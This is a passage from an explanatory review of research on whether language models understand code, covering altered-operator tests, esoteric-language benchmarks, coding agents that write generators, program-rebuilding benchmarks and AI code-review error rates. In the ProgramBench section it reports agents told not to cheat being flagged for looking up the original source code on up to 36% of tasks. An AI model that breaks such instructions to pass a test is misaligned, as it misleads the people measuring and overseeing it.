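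Thimmaiah and colleagues tested whether the extra tokens caused the errors by choosing new symbols that each take up only one token in GPT-4o-mini. If they had, accuracy should have risen, but it fell slightly, from 8.4% to 7.0% when the model answered directly and from 21.8% to 19.3% when it wrote out its steps. This control covered only one fairly weak model, so it doesn't rule out a tokenisation effect in the others.

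### The models that resisted

Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no trouble with swapped operators in short programs, and GPT-5-mini still got 79% right. To see whether this held for longer programs, the researchers used two more sets of 165 programs each. One set contained contest solutions that a language model had translated into the small language, with a median length of 106 lines. The other contained randomly generated programs with deeply nested loops and conditions and a median length of 794 lines. The percentages are again for final values, with small-step rules.

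| Model and programs | Usual rules | Rare letters | Swapped operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, translated | 94 | 93 | 87 |
| GPT-5-mini, translated | 95 | 90 | 65 |
| QwQ 32B, translated | 82 | 63 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, random | 69 | 47 | 39 |
| GPT-5-mini, random | 55 | 23 | 17 |
| QwQ 32B, random | 15 | 1 | 0 |

Gemini's losses on the random programs are only weak evidence that it, too, relies on old meanings, because it lost 22 points with rare letters, which have no old meaning, and only 8 more with swapped operators. The change between short and random programs is even clearer for GPT-5-mini. On the short programs, it lost 1 point with rare letters and another 20 with swapped operators. On the random programs, it lost 32 points with rare letters and only 6 more with swapped operators.

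For these two models, the main problem in short programs was conflict with old meanings, while in very long programs it was having to use unfamiliar rules at all. A drop in accuracy on the random programs alone would not have distinguished these two problems.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini's results show that a model of that generation could follow rules that contradict its training, at least in programs of about a hundred lines. The failures of QwQ and the DeepSeek model therefore do not reflect a general limit of language models.

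### Known algorithms and altered problems

Researchers can also keep the language the same and change the problem that a program has to solve. For example, a program might have to make an amount of money with as few coins as possible. With American coins worth 25, 10, 5 and 1 cents, the standard method is to keep taking the largest coin that fits. If the 5-cent coin is removed, this method makes 30 cents with six coins, a 25 and five 1s, although three 10s would do. A model that recognises the problem and recalls its usual solution will write a program that returns six.

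The altered problem is also harder, because a correct program has to compare different combinations of coins. A lower score therefore doesn't show that a model failed to adapt. The kind of error is again more informative. If most of the failed programs take the largest coin first, the models are reusing the old algorithm. If they compare combinations but contain mistakes, the models have adapted to the change but implemented the new algorithm incorrectly. In tests from 2026, models did much worse on problems altered in this way than on the originals, and they failed mostly because they chose the wrong algorithm.

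For *AlgBench*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had experts write more than 3,000 new problems covering 27 algorithms. Earlier tests of this kind usually took their problems from textbooks and contest websites, which, as *AlgBench* points out, makes contamination likely. The models tested included the reasoning models Gemini 3 Pro, o3 and a version of DeepSeek-V3.2. Accuracy reached 92% on tasks that don't involve finding a best solution, but was about 49% on tasks that require the best solution overall, such as those that call for dynamic programming. Dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing and combining the answers to smaller ones, would solve the coin problem without the 5-cent coin.

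This gap of more than 40 points doesn't measure adaptation, because the two groups contain different problems and dynamic programming is hard for people as well. A model that relies on recognition could also still solve a new problem if the problem calls for a familiar algorithm. To separate adaptation from difficulty, each new problem would need to be paired with one of similar difficulty that the usual algorithm solves.

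Sun and colleagues also found that models sometimes started with the right algorithm and then abandoned it too early. They link this to necessary stretches of routine text, where the next token is almost certain. The template view predicts the opposite mistake, because a model that relied on remembered solutions should keep using an algorithm after it has stopped working.

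## Can models handle languages and programs unlike their training data?

Researchers can also test models in languages the models have rarely seen, rather than changing the rules of a familiar one. In early 2026, GPT-5.4 solved at most 11% of a set of short problems in each of five obscure languages when it had to write out each program itself. As a coding agent that could run code and build its own tools, it solved nearly all of the same problems in four of those languages. It is disputed how much of the low scores is due to unfamiliarity and how much to the languages being hard to write, and whether the high scores count as comprehension.

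In these tests, models write programs instead of predicting what a given program outputs, so the results are less direct evidence of comprehension than output prediction would be.

### A language with eight commands

Esoteric languages are programming languages that people invent as jokes, puzzles or experiments. Many can in principle compute anything that Python can, but hardly anyone uses them for real work, so little public code is written in them.

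The best known is Brainfuck. Its programs work on a tape, a row of cells that each hold a number and start at zero. A pointer marks the current cell. There are only eight commands, each a single character:

- `>` and `<` move the pointer one cell to the right or left.
- `+` and `-` add 1 to the current cell or subtract 1 from it.
- `[` and `]` mark a loop, which repeats for as long as the current cell is not zero.
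- `,` reads one character of input, and `.` prints one.

This program adds 2 and 3:

```
++>+++<[->+<]
```

| Point in the run | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| After `++` | 2 | 0 |
| After `>+++<` | 2 | 3 |
| After one pass of the loop | 1 | 4 |
| After two passes | 0 | 5 |

Each pass through the loop subtracts 1 from the first cell, moves right, adds 1 to the second cell and moves back. The loop stops when the first cell reaches zero, which leaves 5 in the second.

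Adding two numbers that a user types in is much harder. Brainfuck reads 35 as the characters 3 and 5, which it stores as the codes 51 and 53. The program has to turn the codes into digits, add them with carries, handle minus signs and turn the result back into characters, while in Python one short line does all of this.

### Low scores on easy problems

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026, revised May 2026) contains 80 programming problems that can be solved in any language. The 20 easiest include adding two numbers, and the 20 hardest include counting how many pairs in a list are out of order. A program counts as correct only if its output exactly matches the expected output on all six tests. Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Every prompt included documentation for the language being tested.

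The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. The table shows the highest score any model reached in each esoteric language, and GPT-5.4's most common kind of error when it had only the documentation. For comparison, nearly 685,000 repositories on GitHub carry the Python tag.

| Language | What a program looks like | Tagged GitHub repositories | Best score (%) | GPT-5.4's main error |
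|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight symbols that work on a tape | 2,028 | 6.2 | Wrong output |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0 | Invalid program |
| Befunge-98 | A grid that the computer reads in several directions | 86 | 11.2 | Wrong output |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions | 25 | 1.2 | Invalid program |
| Shakespeare | The script of a play | 11 | 2.5 | Invalid program |

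GPT-5.4 had the top score, 11.2%, solving 9 of the 80 problems. It had up to five attempts at each problem and saw the interpreter's output after every failure. With one attempt and only the documentation, no model scored above 6.2% in any language. No model solved any problem outside the 20 easiest.

Adding three solved examples to the prompt hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but their published scores show a gain of 0.25 points across all models and languages, from 26 of 2,000 problems solved to 31. Both gains are small compared with the gap with Python. Examples can help more when a language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

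GPT-5.4 made two main kinds of error. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs were valid, and 35 to 60% of its failures ran to the end but printed the wrong output. It typically had the right general algorithm but made a mistake implementing it, such as moving the pointer one cell too far. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, the interpreter rejected 70 to 100% of the failed programs before they could run. For example, GPT-5.4 answered one Whitespace problem with an English introduction and visible symbols, although its instructions were to write only whitespace.

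Sharma and Chopra link this division to rarity. They say models know the two more common languages well enough to write valid code but have not learned the grammar of the three rarer ones. Their own counts don't support that division, because Befunge-98, which they place in the more common group, has fewer repositories than Whitespace, which they don't.

### Rare, or just hard to write?

A low score in Brainfuck might reflect how little Brainfuck a model has seen, or how laborious the language is for anyone. Sharma and Chopra reply to this objection with evidence that difficulty alone does not reduce good models to single-digit scores:

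1. AI systems have solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.
2. They have also made new discoveries, such as a faster way to multiply certain matrices.
3. Models stay accurate in mainstream languages that are less common than Python, such as Rust.
4. When a mathematical task gets harder only because it has more nested steps, accuracy declines gradually and doesn't drop to zero.

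The first two points concern problems that need difficult ideas, whereas adding two numbers in Brainfuck needs a simple idea and a lot of careful bookkeeping. Someone who can prove a hard theorem may still make a mistake when writing several thousand plus signs and arrows. Rust is a better comparison, but it is far easier to write than Brainfuck and far more common. The fourth point is also relevant, though a model can also score zero because every program is long and a single mistake breaks it.

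Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that determining the cause would require a controlled experiment, such as one that varies how much of an invented language appears in the training data while keeping the language's complexity fixed. They also say the languages are hard by design, and that this matters more than their rarity in explaining the benchmark's difficulty. Unfamiliar symbols alone don't necessarily reduce accuracy much. In short programs, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost no accuracy when Thimmaiah and colleagues used rare letters as operators.

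### The same problems with tools

An experiment in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) separates the two causes better. The researchers gave the same 80 problems to six coding agents, but left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through a language's problems in order, kept its files from one problem to the next, and could run programs as often as it liked. It could submit up to three times per problem, and after each submission it learned only how many of the six hidden tests had passed. Scores are percentages of problems solved.

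| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

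The averages span 88 points, although the same six agents are within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified.

All six agents scored higher in Whitespace than in Brainfuck, which has 16 times as many repositories. GPT-5.4 also solved every problem in Shakespeare, the rarest of the four languages. Rarity therefore doesn't explain which of these languages were hard for the agents, though it may still explain part of the gap with Python. In Whitespace, Kimi K2.5 went from 0% in the earlier test to 31.3%, and GPT-5.4 went from 0% to 100%. The earlier zeros were probably due more to the difficulty of producing a page of invisible characters in one reply than to an inability to learn the language.

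Brainfuck shows where the improvement came from. These are GPT-5.4's results under four sets of conditions, two from each study:

| Conditions | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, with documentation | 2 |
| Up to five attempts, with the interpreter's output after each | 5 |
| Coding agent that has to write Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Coding agent that can use other languages to generate Brainfuck | 79 |

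Under the last set of conditions, the agent wrote a Python program whose output was a Brainfuck program, a technique that Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. Nothing in the prompt suggested it. A generator can be very simple. This function produces the loop from the earlier example, for a target cell any distance away:

```
def add_into(k):
    return "[-" + ">" * k + "+" + "<" * k + "]"
```

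Calling `add_into(1)` gives `[->+<]`, and `add_into(7)` gives the same loop with seven arrows in each direction. Someone writing Brainfuck by hand has to count those arrows every time, while the Python program counts them automatically and can give the cells names. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a Brainfuck program that adds two typed numbers, it first wrote 1,884 characters by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests.

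When Sharma and colleagues forbade this technique, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. Generators written in other common languages also worked. Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

The drop supports the view that Brainfuck is mainly hard to write, at least for the strongest models. A generator still has to produce correct Brainfuck, so an agent that didn't know what the commands do would fail with or without one. A generator also lets the agent do most of its planning in a language it knows well, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. But the same two agents wrote Whitespace and Shakespeare without much help from generators. Sharma and colleagues report on the project's website that the ban barely affected the agents' scores in those languages.

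### A detour, or a way of understanding?

The agents' score of 99.7% on this test doesn't establish comprehension. A sceptic could say that they avoided the unfamiliar language instead of understanding it, since they translated the task into Python and failed on about two thirds of the problems when they had to work in Brainfuck itself. They could also run every attempt, so they rarely had to work out what a piece of Brainfuck would do.

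Sharma and colleagues favour a different interpretation, that agents use tools and feedback to "build a working model of the target language". Human programmers also usually write long programs in a more convenient language and use a compiler to translate them into the computer's own instructions. An agent that writes a generator is writing a small compiler, which it can't do without knowing precisely what each command does. For example, the function `add_into` would corrupt every later step if the pointer ended the loop in the wrong cell.

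The results are evidence against the idea that an agent could succeed by blindly changing its generator until the output looked right, because more chances to run code did not help every model. When Sharma and colleagues raised the limit on interpreter runs per problem from 3 to 5, 15 and 30, and then removed it, Opus 4.6 improved in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, but Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom throughout. Opus 4.6 also solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6 used, which suggests that it reused what it had learned.

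The second interpretation better fits what the agents did, but it concerns a different skill from reading code. An agent that builds a program from parts it has designed and tested knows what each part is for, while a reviewer of somebody else's program has to work that out. Neither study gave models an unfamiliar Brainfuck program and asked for its output, so an agent that writes the language well through a generator might still read it badly.

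### Advice and working parts

Sharma and colleagues tried two kinds of help to see whether weaker agents would do better if told to write a generator. The first was written advice, drawn from Opus 4.6's work, to write a generator, build reusable parts, test them locally, and regenerate faulty code instead of patching it. The second added a small library of working Python code, with functions for assigning cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, and a simulator for Befunge-98. The library contained no solutions to any of the problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

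| Agent and language | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini had trouble building the parts of a generator. They evidently didn't lack the idea, since telling them about it changed little. A function that prints a decimal number in Brainfuck has to split the number into digits using only loops, additions and subtractions, and one misplaced arrow makes the result wrong. An agent advised to "build reusable parts" still has to do all of that work.

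Because the library does this work in advance, it also supplies much of the Brainfuck knowledge the task would otherwise require. With the library, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6's total of 64 solved Brainfuck problems, but it could do so largely by writing Python. The result is therefore better evidence of where weaker agents get stuck than of how well they understand Brainfuck. Haiku 4.5 could not combine the library's ready-made parts into working programs.

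All these agents date from early 2026 or before, so newer models may score higher. GPT-5.4 already came close to the highest possible score with tools, so a test of later models would need harder problems or a ban on generators to reveal much. Sharma and Chopra scheduled the benchmark's first update for November 2026, with at least 40 new private problems.

### Rebuilding whole programs from their behaviour

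Esoteric languages make short, familiar tasks unfamiliar by changing the notation. Two other benchmarks from 2026 use ordinary languages but hide the source code. An agent with no internet access gets a finished program it can run, along with its documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The agent has to try inputs, guess the rule behind the outputs and test the guess, which is nearly the reverse of output prediction.

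The research organisation Epoch AI developed one of these benchmarks with METR, a group that tests AI systems, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced it in June. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, presented the other, built mostly at Meta, in May. The results at launch look contradictory:

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs to rebuild | 25 | 200 |
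| Example tests for the agent | Yes | No |
| Limit for each attempt | 1 billion tokens, more for the largest programs | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Standard for a solved task | Passes every test | Passes every test |
| Best result at launch | Claude Opus 4.7, 56% | No model solved any task |

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 44% on MirrorCode and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32%, and that no model solved any of the largest tasks. Opus 4.7 was also the best of nine models on ProgramBench, but it passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the tasks.

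Program size doesn't fully explain this difference. Half of the ProgramBench programs have fewer than about 8,600 lines of code. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

Effort probably matters more. The gotree run cost $251, while Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench task. The time limit rarely cut runs short, since agents submitted their work on their own in 98.1% of all ProgramBench runs. GPT-5.4, at its default settings, used a median of only 17 commands and wrote nearly all its code in a single edit. Within a week of the benchmark's release, Lieret (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task at two of its higher reasoning settings.

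The scoring is also severe. The median ProgramBench task has 770 tests, and the agent sees none of them. If a rebuilt program had a 99.5% chance of passing each test, independently, it would pass them all only

0.995⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 0.02

or 2% of the time. Real errors cluster, so this overstates the problem, but a score of zero is compatible with programs that mostly work. The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, and by the strict standard they count as failures.

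*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that no agent could fully solve these tasks, but GPT-5.5's success shows that this is not true of every task. Yang and colleagues also checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the documentation. An agent can discover any behaviour by running the original program, but only if it tries the right input.

### Could the models have remembered the originals?

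The software in both benchmarks comes largely or entirely from public projects, so a model's training data may include the source code. An agent that has memorized how the original works has less to discover.

For MirrorCode, Epoch AI screened the target programs for signs that models had memorised their code. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but doesn't rule out that it helped. The successes support this conclusion more strongly than the failures do, because a program well known enough for models to memorise parts of it may also be larger and harder to rebuild.

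Checks for matching text can also miss cases they are not designed to find, in which a model reproduces the logic of a program from its training data in code that looks different. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) study these cases in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*.

In another check on ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues made agents write in a different language from the original, which should lower the scores of agents that copy remembered code. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 did score lower, but the scores of all three GPT models rose by 4.2%, and the other four models' scores hardly changed. These results aren't clear evidence that agents did or didn't rely on remembered code, because an agent can still reuse a remembered algorithm in a new language, and switching languages can affect scores for other reasons. For example, agents chose Python for 51% of their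 programs under this rule, up from 36%, and some may be better at Python than at the language they would otherwise have picked.

The agents' programs did not look like copies of the originals. Among those that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and the median number of files was 3, compared with 15. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely in most cases, but the agents could still have remembered how the originals worked.

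When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but told the agents not to cheat, a panel of nine AI judges flagged Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36% of tasks, Opus 4.6 on 21% and Gemini 3 Flash on 20%. The judges often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain. Most of the flagged agents had looked up the source code, which they would have had less reason to do if they could recall it.

Ofir Press, another member of the ProgramBench team, points out that models score close to zero when such benchmarks first appear, which they wouldn't do if they had memorised the answers (Press, 2026). *ProgramBench Vetted*, a 50-task remake by the company Vetto, which also audited the original, adds that a model that has read a program's code can't necessarily retrieve it from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often can't answer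 when asked what B is.

These arguments count against the idea that models recite whole programs, but they don't rule out partial memory, which could help a model pass many tests without producing a full solution. For example, a model that remembers how a compression tool lays out its files could get that part right without discovering it, and still fail the task because of one unusual error message.

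## What this means for models that review code

A code reviewer reads a program that someone else wrote and decides whether it does its job. The reviewer can err by approving a faulty program (false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (false rejection). In tests from November 2026, most models missed few of the known faults in short programs, but some rejected a large share of the correct programs.

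On the template view, a reviewer that answers from a remembered routine should approve a faulty program that looks like the routine, and may reject a correct program that does a familiar job in an unusual way. It should accept correct programs in their usual form. If models work out what a program does, familiarity should matter little, and both mistakes should become more common as programs get longer or more intricate. On the third view, recognition causes mistakes only when the reviewer doesn't check the code, so it should wrongly approve less altered familiar code when it has room to examine each line.

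Neither the false acceptance rate nor the false rejection rate means much without the other. A model that rejects 90% of all programs at random accepts only 10% of the faulty ones, but it also rejects 90% of the correct ones. The two rates add up to 100% for any reviewer whose verdicts don't depend on the code. The further the sum falls below 100%, the better the reviewer distinguishes correct programs from faulty ones.

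### Models that rejected correct programs

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested whether five models could tell if a Python function met a written requirement. The models were released in 2024 and 2025, included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and judged the code without running it. The functions came in pairs, one correct and one faulty, from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. The prompts ranged from one that asked only for a verdict to one that asked for a verdict, then an explanation, then a corrected program.

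Models judged programs more strictly when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs when asked only for a verdict, and 73.2% when asked for all three. Across all models and benchmarks, false rejection rose from 41.9% to 60.7%, while false acceptance fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. The sum of the two rates grew from 53% to 69%, so the verdicts also became less informative.

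Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48% of them, the model claimed the algorithm was wrong, often without naming an input that would make it fail. The model invented a requirement in another 14%, claimed there was a mistake at a boundary (such as a loop that stops one step early) in 13%, and misread the requirement in 12%.

Template recognition doesn't explain this well. The correct HumanEval and MBPP programs are the benchmarks' own solutions, which have been public since 2021, so a model that judged code by resemblance should have accepted them. Instead, a model asked to find and fix faults may invent one, much as it can invent a value when a prompt leaves a blank for it. But some of the rejections were not mistakes.

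### Correct programs that turned out to be faulty

Farrag repeated the study in November 2026 with six models from six companies, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. None of them could run code. Before scoring the answers, Farrag checked the programs and found serious problems with their labels:

- The released MBPP tests sat inside a function that nothing called, so every program that loaded passed them, including 252 faulty ones.
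- The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 different requirements, so one wrong label could count against a model several times.
- Of 528 different faulty MBPP programs, 277 did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompt tells reviewers to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of them were correct.
- Of the 40 faulty QuixBugs programs, 35 passed the tests released with them.

Farrag removed programs whose labels failed stronger tests and added Java versions of the HumanEval programs. The resulting set had 424 supposedly correct programs and 612 faulty ones. The models had rejected 135 of the 424 at least once under the fullest prompt, so Farrag examined each of these for real faults and found one in more than half. For example, one MBPP program is supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7 it returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is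 not divisible by 7.

In all, 79 of the 424 programs were faulty. The adjudicated labels leave out those 79 and restore some programs that the stronger tests had wrongly excluded. The table shows how much the labels matter. All figures are percentages.

| Models and labels | Prompt | False rejection | False acceptance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | Verdict only | 41.9 | 11.5 | 53.4 |
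| | Explain and fix | 60.7 | 7.9 | 68.6 |
| Farrag's models, original labels | Verdict only | 14.9 | 6.8 | 21.7 |
| | Explain and fix | 20.3 | 5.6 | 25.9 |
| Farrag's models, adjudicated labels | Verdict only | 3.7 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| | Explain and fix | 5.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 |

Much of the improvement is real, because the newer models rejected correct programs about a third as often as the older ones even on the original labels. Correcting the labels removed most of the false rejections that remained. The corrected rate may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for faults mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

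### Planted faults and faults nobody planted

The false acceptance rate of about 1% is low, but it covers only faults that somebody planted or collected for a benchmark, and it excludes the 79 newly discovered faulty programs.

Farrag's figures give a rough estimate that, under the fullest prompt, the six models accepted those 79 faulty programs about 40% of the time. The models rejected supposedly correct programs and supplied a usable fix 406 times, and 285 of those rejections concerned the 79. Six models judging 79 programs give 474 verdicts, so about 60% were rejections. In 29 of the programs, the only fault is a minor one that appears at a numeric limit, such as a sum too large for Java's ordinary whole numbers. Without those programs, the models still accepted roughly 30%.

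The wrong labels can even reverse a comparison between models. Of the 424 programs, 79 were faulty, so a perfect reviewer would have rejected 18.6%. Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, rejected only 3.8%, or about 16 programs, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Opus must have accepted at least 63 of the faulty programs, but the wrong labels make it look like the better reviewer because it rejected fewer programs.

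The planted faults may be easy partly because models recognise them. QuixBugs dates from 2017, and the faulty HumanEval programs from 2023. The study did not test whether the models remembered these programs, so this is an inference from their age.

The unplanned faults are better evidence of comprehension, because the benchmarks present those programs as correct and memory of the benchmark would lead a model to call them correct. In the last large round of checks, Farrag confirmed 39 new faulty programs, and a model had already identified the fault in 29 of them. Some of these findings may not reflect comprehension, since 28 of the 39 programs were Java translations, many with faults typical of that language. A model that routinely flags Java arithmetic for overflow would find such faults without tracing the code.

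### A hundred submissions, ten of them faulty

If programmers submit 100 short programs and 10 are faulty, then at the adjudicated rates a reviewer that gives only a verdict would wrongly reject about 3 of the 90 correct programs (3.7%), and one that explains and fixes would wrongly reject about 5 (5.9%).

| Expected result | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected, out of 90 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
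| Faulty programs rejected, out of 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Fixes that pass the tests | None requested | 9.2 |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 25% | 35% |

The team gets about nine usable repairs in exchange for two more false alarms. In 99.5% of the reviews that correctly rejected a faulty program, the explanation pointed to the planted fault, according to other models used as judges. The fixes passed the task's tests 93.1% of the time, and 85.1% of the time where stronger tests were available. Fixes are riskier when the program was already correct. Of the 121 fixes proposed for programs with no confirmed fault, 35 failed the tests or did not run.

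The last row of the table depends heavily on how common faults are. With d for the share of submissions that are faulty, R for the false rejection rate and A for the false acceptance rate, the share of rejections that are wrong is

R(1 − d) / [R(1 − d) + (1 − A)d]

If only 1 program in 100 is faulty, about 85% of the explain-and-fix reviewer's rejections are wrong, even though the reviewer is no worse. If the ten faults resemble the unplanned ones in the benchmarks, the reviewer catches about six of them instead of nearly all.

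### Giving the reviewer something to run

Farrag also ran the examples printed in each requirement and showed the models the results. This barely helped, changing false rejection on the adjudicated labels by 0.4 points, which could be chance. Printed examples tend to be simple, and many of the newly found faults appeared only on unusual inputs, such as negative numbers or very large ones.

An agent that could run code did not always check programs properly either. OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra at medium reasoning effort, reviewed 300 HumanEval programs. It accepted none of the 157 faulty ones but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct, some of which may have real faults. It issued commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of these, it ran only its own corrected version, which doesn't show that the original fails. It ran the submitted program as written only once.

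Jin and Chen propose a filter that runs both the original program and the proposed fix. The filter overturns the rejection if the two behave identically on the benchmark's tests and on newly generated inputs, or if only the fix fails. For their models, this cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. With Farrag's models, it overturned 62 of 195 rejections of supposedly correct Python programs. It had less to correct there because many of those rejections were justified.

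### Hardware designs and the order of the answer

Python exercises are about the most familiar code there is. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) instead tested 12 models in November 2026 on Verilog, a language for describing the behaviour of computer chips. It used 114 pairs of designs, each with one correct and one faulty design for the same specification. In 97 pairs, the fault is a mistake a language model made when trying to write the design. In the other 17, engineers inserted the fault by hand. The models reviewed one design at a time and could not simulate it.

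The table gives error rates, in percent, for seven of the models. The last column gives the median length of each model's correct answers, including any hidden reasoning.

| Model | False acceptance | False rejection | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 477 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9 | 5.3 | 903 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 11.4 | 384 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 13.2 | 431 |
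| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 28.9 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3 | 41.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 58.8 | 79 |

Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faults. The models differed mainly in how many correct designs they rejected. The five that typically answered in fewer than 100 tokens rejected between 29% and 59% of the correct designs, while none of the other seven rejected more than 16%.

The short-answer models include some older ones, so age could explain part of this gap. Mahmud therefore changed the instructions for three of them. With the standard prompt, models give the verdict before the reason. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the models to trace the design step by step, but still after the verdict, lowered it by 1 point. Making both changes raised it by 13 points. In one review with the standard prompt, Gemma 4 called a design correct, then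 worked through the logic and concluded that it was faulty.

This helps explain why giving explanations did not make the models in Jin and Chen's study more accurate. Their prompts also ask for the verdict first, so any reasoning came too late to affect it. The result fits the third view, that a reviewer needs a chance to check a first impression. When GPT-4.1 reasoned first, its false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its false acceptance rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

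Some of the rejections look like recognition failing on unusual code, as the template view predicts. For example, models rejected designs for using legal but newer language features. They also misapplied Verilog's bit-width rules, which is a failure of comprehension, and made up timing requirements.

Mahmud's comparison supports the distinction between planted and unplanned faults. For 42 designs, it included both a genuine mistake by a model and a fault planted by changing a single operation or value. The 12 reviewers missed the genuine mistakes in 28 of 504 cases and the planted faults in 9 of 504. A changed symbol may stand out more than a model's own mistake, which sits in code that otherwise fits together. Most of the correct designs come from a public collection and may be in the models' training data, so these rates may not hold for a company's private designs.

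### Finding the same fault after a harmless rewrite

A model that understands a fault should still find it after someone renames a variable or adds a comment. Haroon, Khan and colleagues tested this in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (2025) with ten models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They put a simple fault into Python and Java programs of at least 50 lines and asked the models for the faulty line's number. When a model succeeded, they rewrote the program without changing its behaviour and asked again. The models then missed the same fault in 78% of cases.

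One of the programs places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another, a standard exercise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the bug, a loop that ended one row too early. After the researchers renamed the main function to `howManyQueens` and the board to `final_result` and added a false comment, the model identified a different line as the bug.

The 78% figure probably overstates the effect of the rewriting. Suppose a model finds any given fault on 30% of its attempts. If researchers keep only the faults it found and ask again about the same unchanged programs, it will fail 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 originally found between 32% and 59% of the Python faults, depending on their type, and several other models found fewer than 20%. Asking twice about each unchanged program would show how much of the loss comes from this inconsistency.

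Inconsistency can't explain everything, because accuracy fell further with more rewriting. In Python, the average fell from 42.9% with one change to 29.3% with eight. But added text also moves the faulty line, and a model that finds the fault but miscounts the lines gets no credit. Miscounting would also help explain why 56% of the faults that models found were in the first quarter of a program and only 6% in the last quarter.

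The effect of each type of rewriting bears on the template view. Models found 29.0% of the faults again when the rewrite used misleading variable names, compared with 25.6% for misleading comments and 20.4% for added code that never runs. Misleading names did the least damage, as in *When Names Disappear*, which counts against recognition by name. Adding code that never runs leaves the familiar names in place and gives the reviewer more to read, so distraction better explains the largest loss.

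### Scores that reward resemblance

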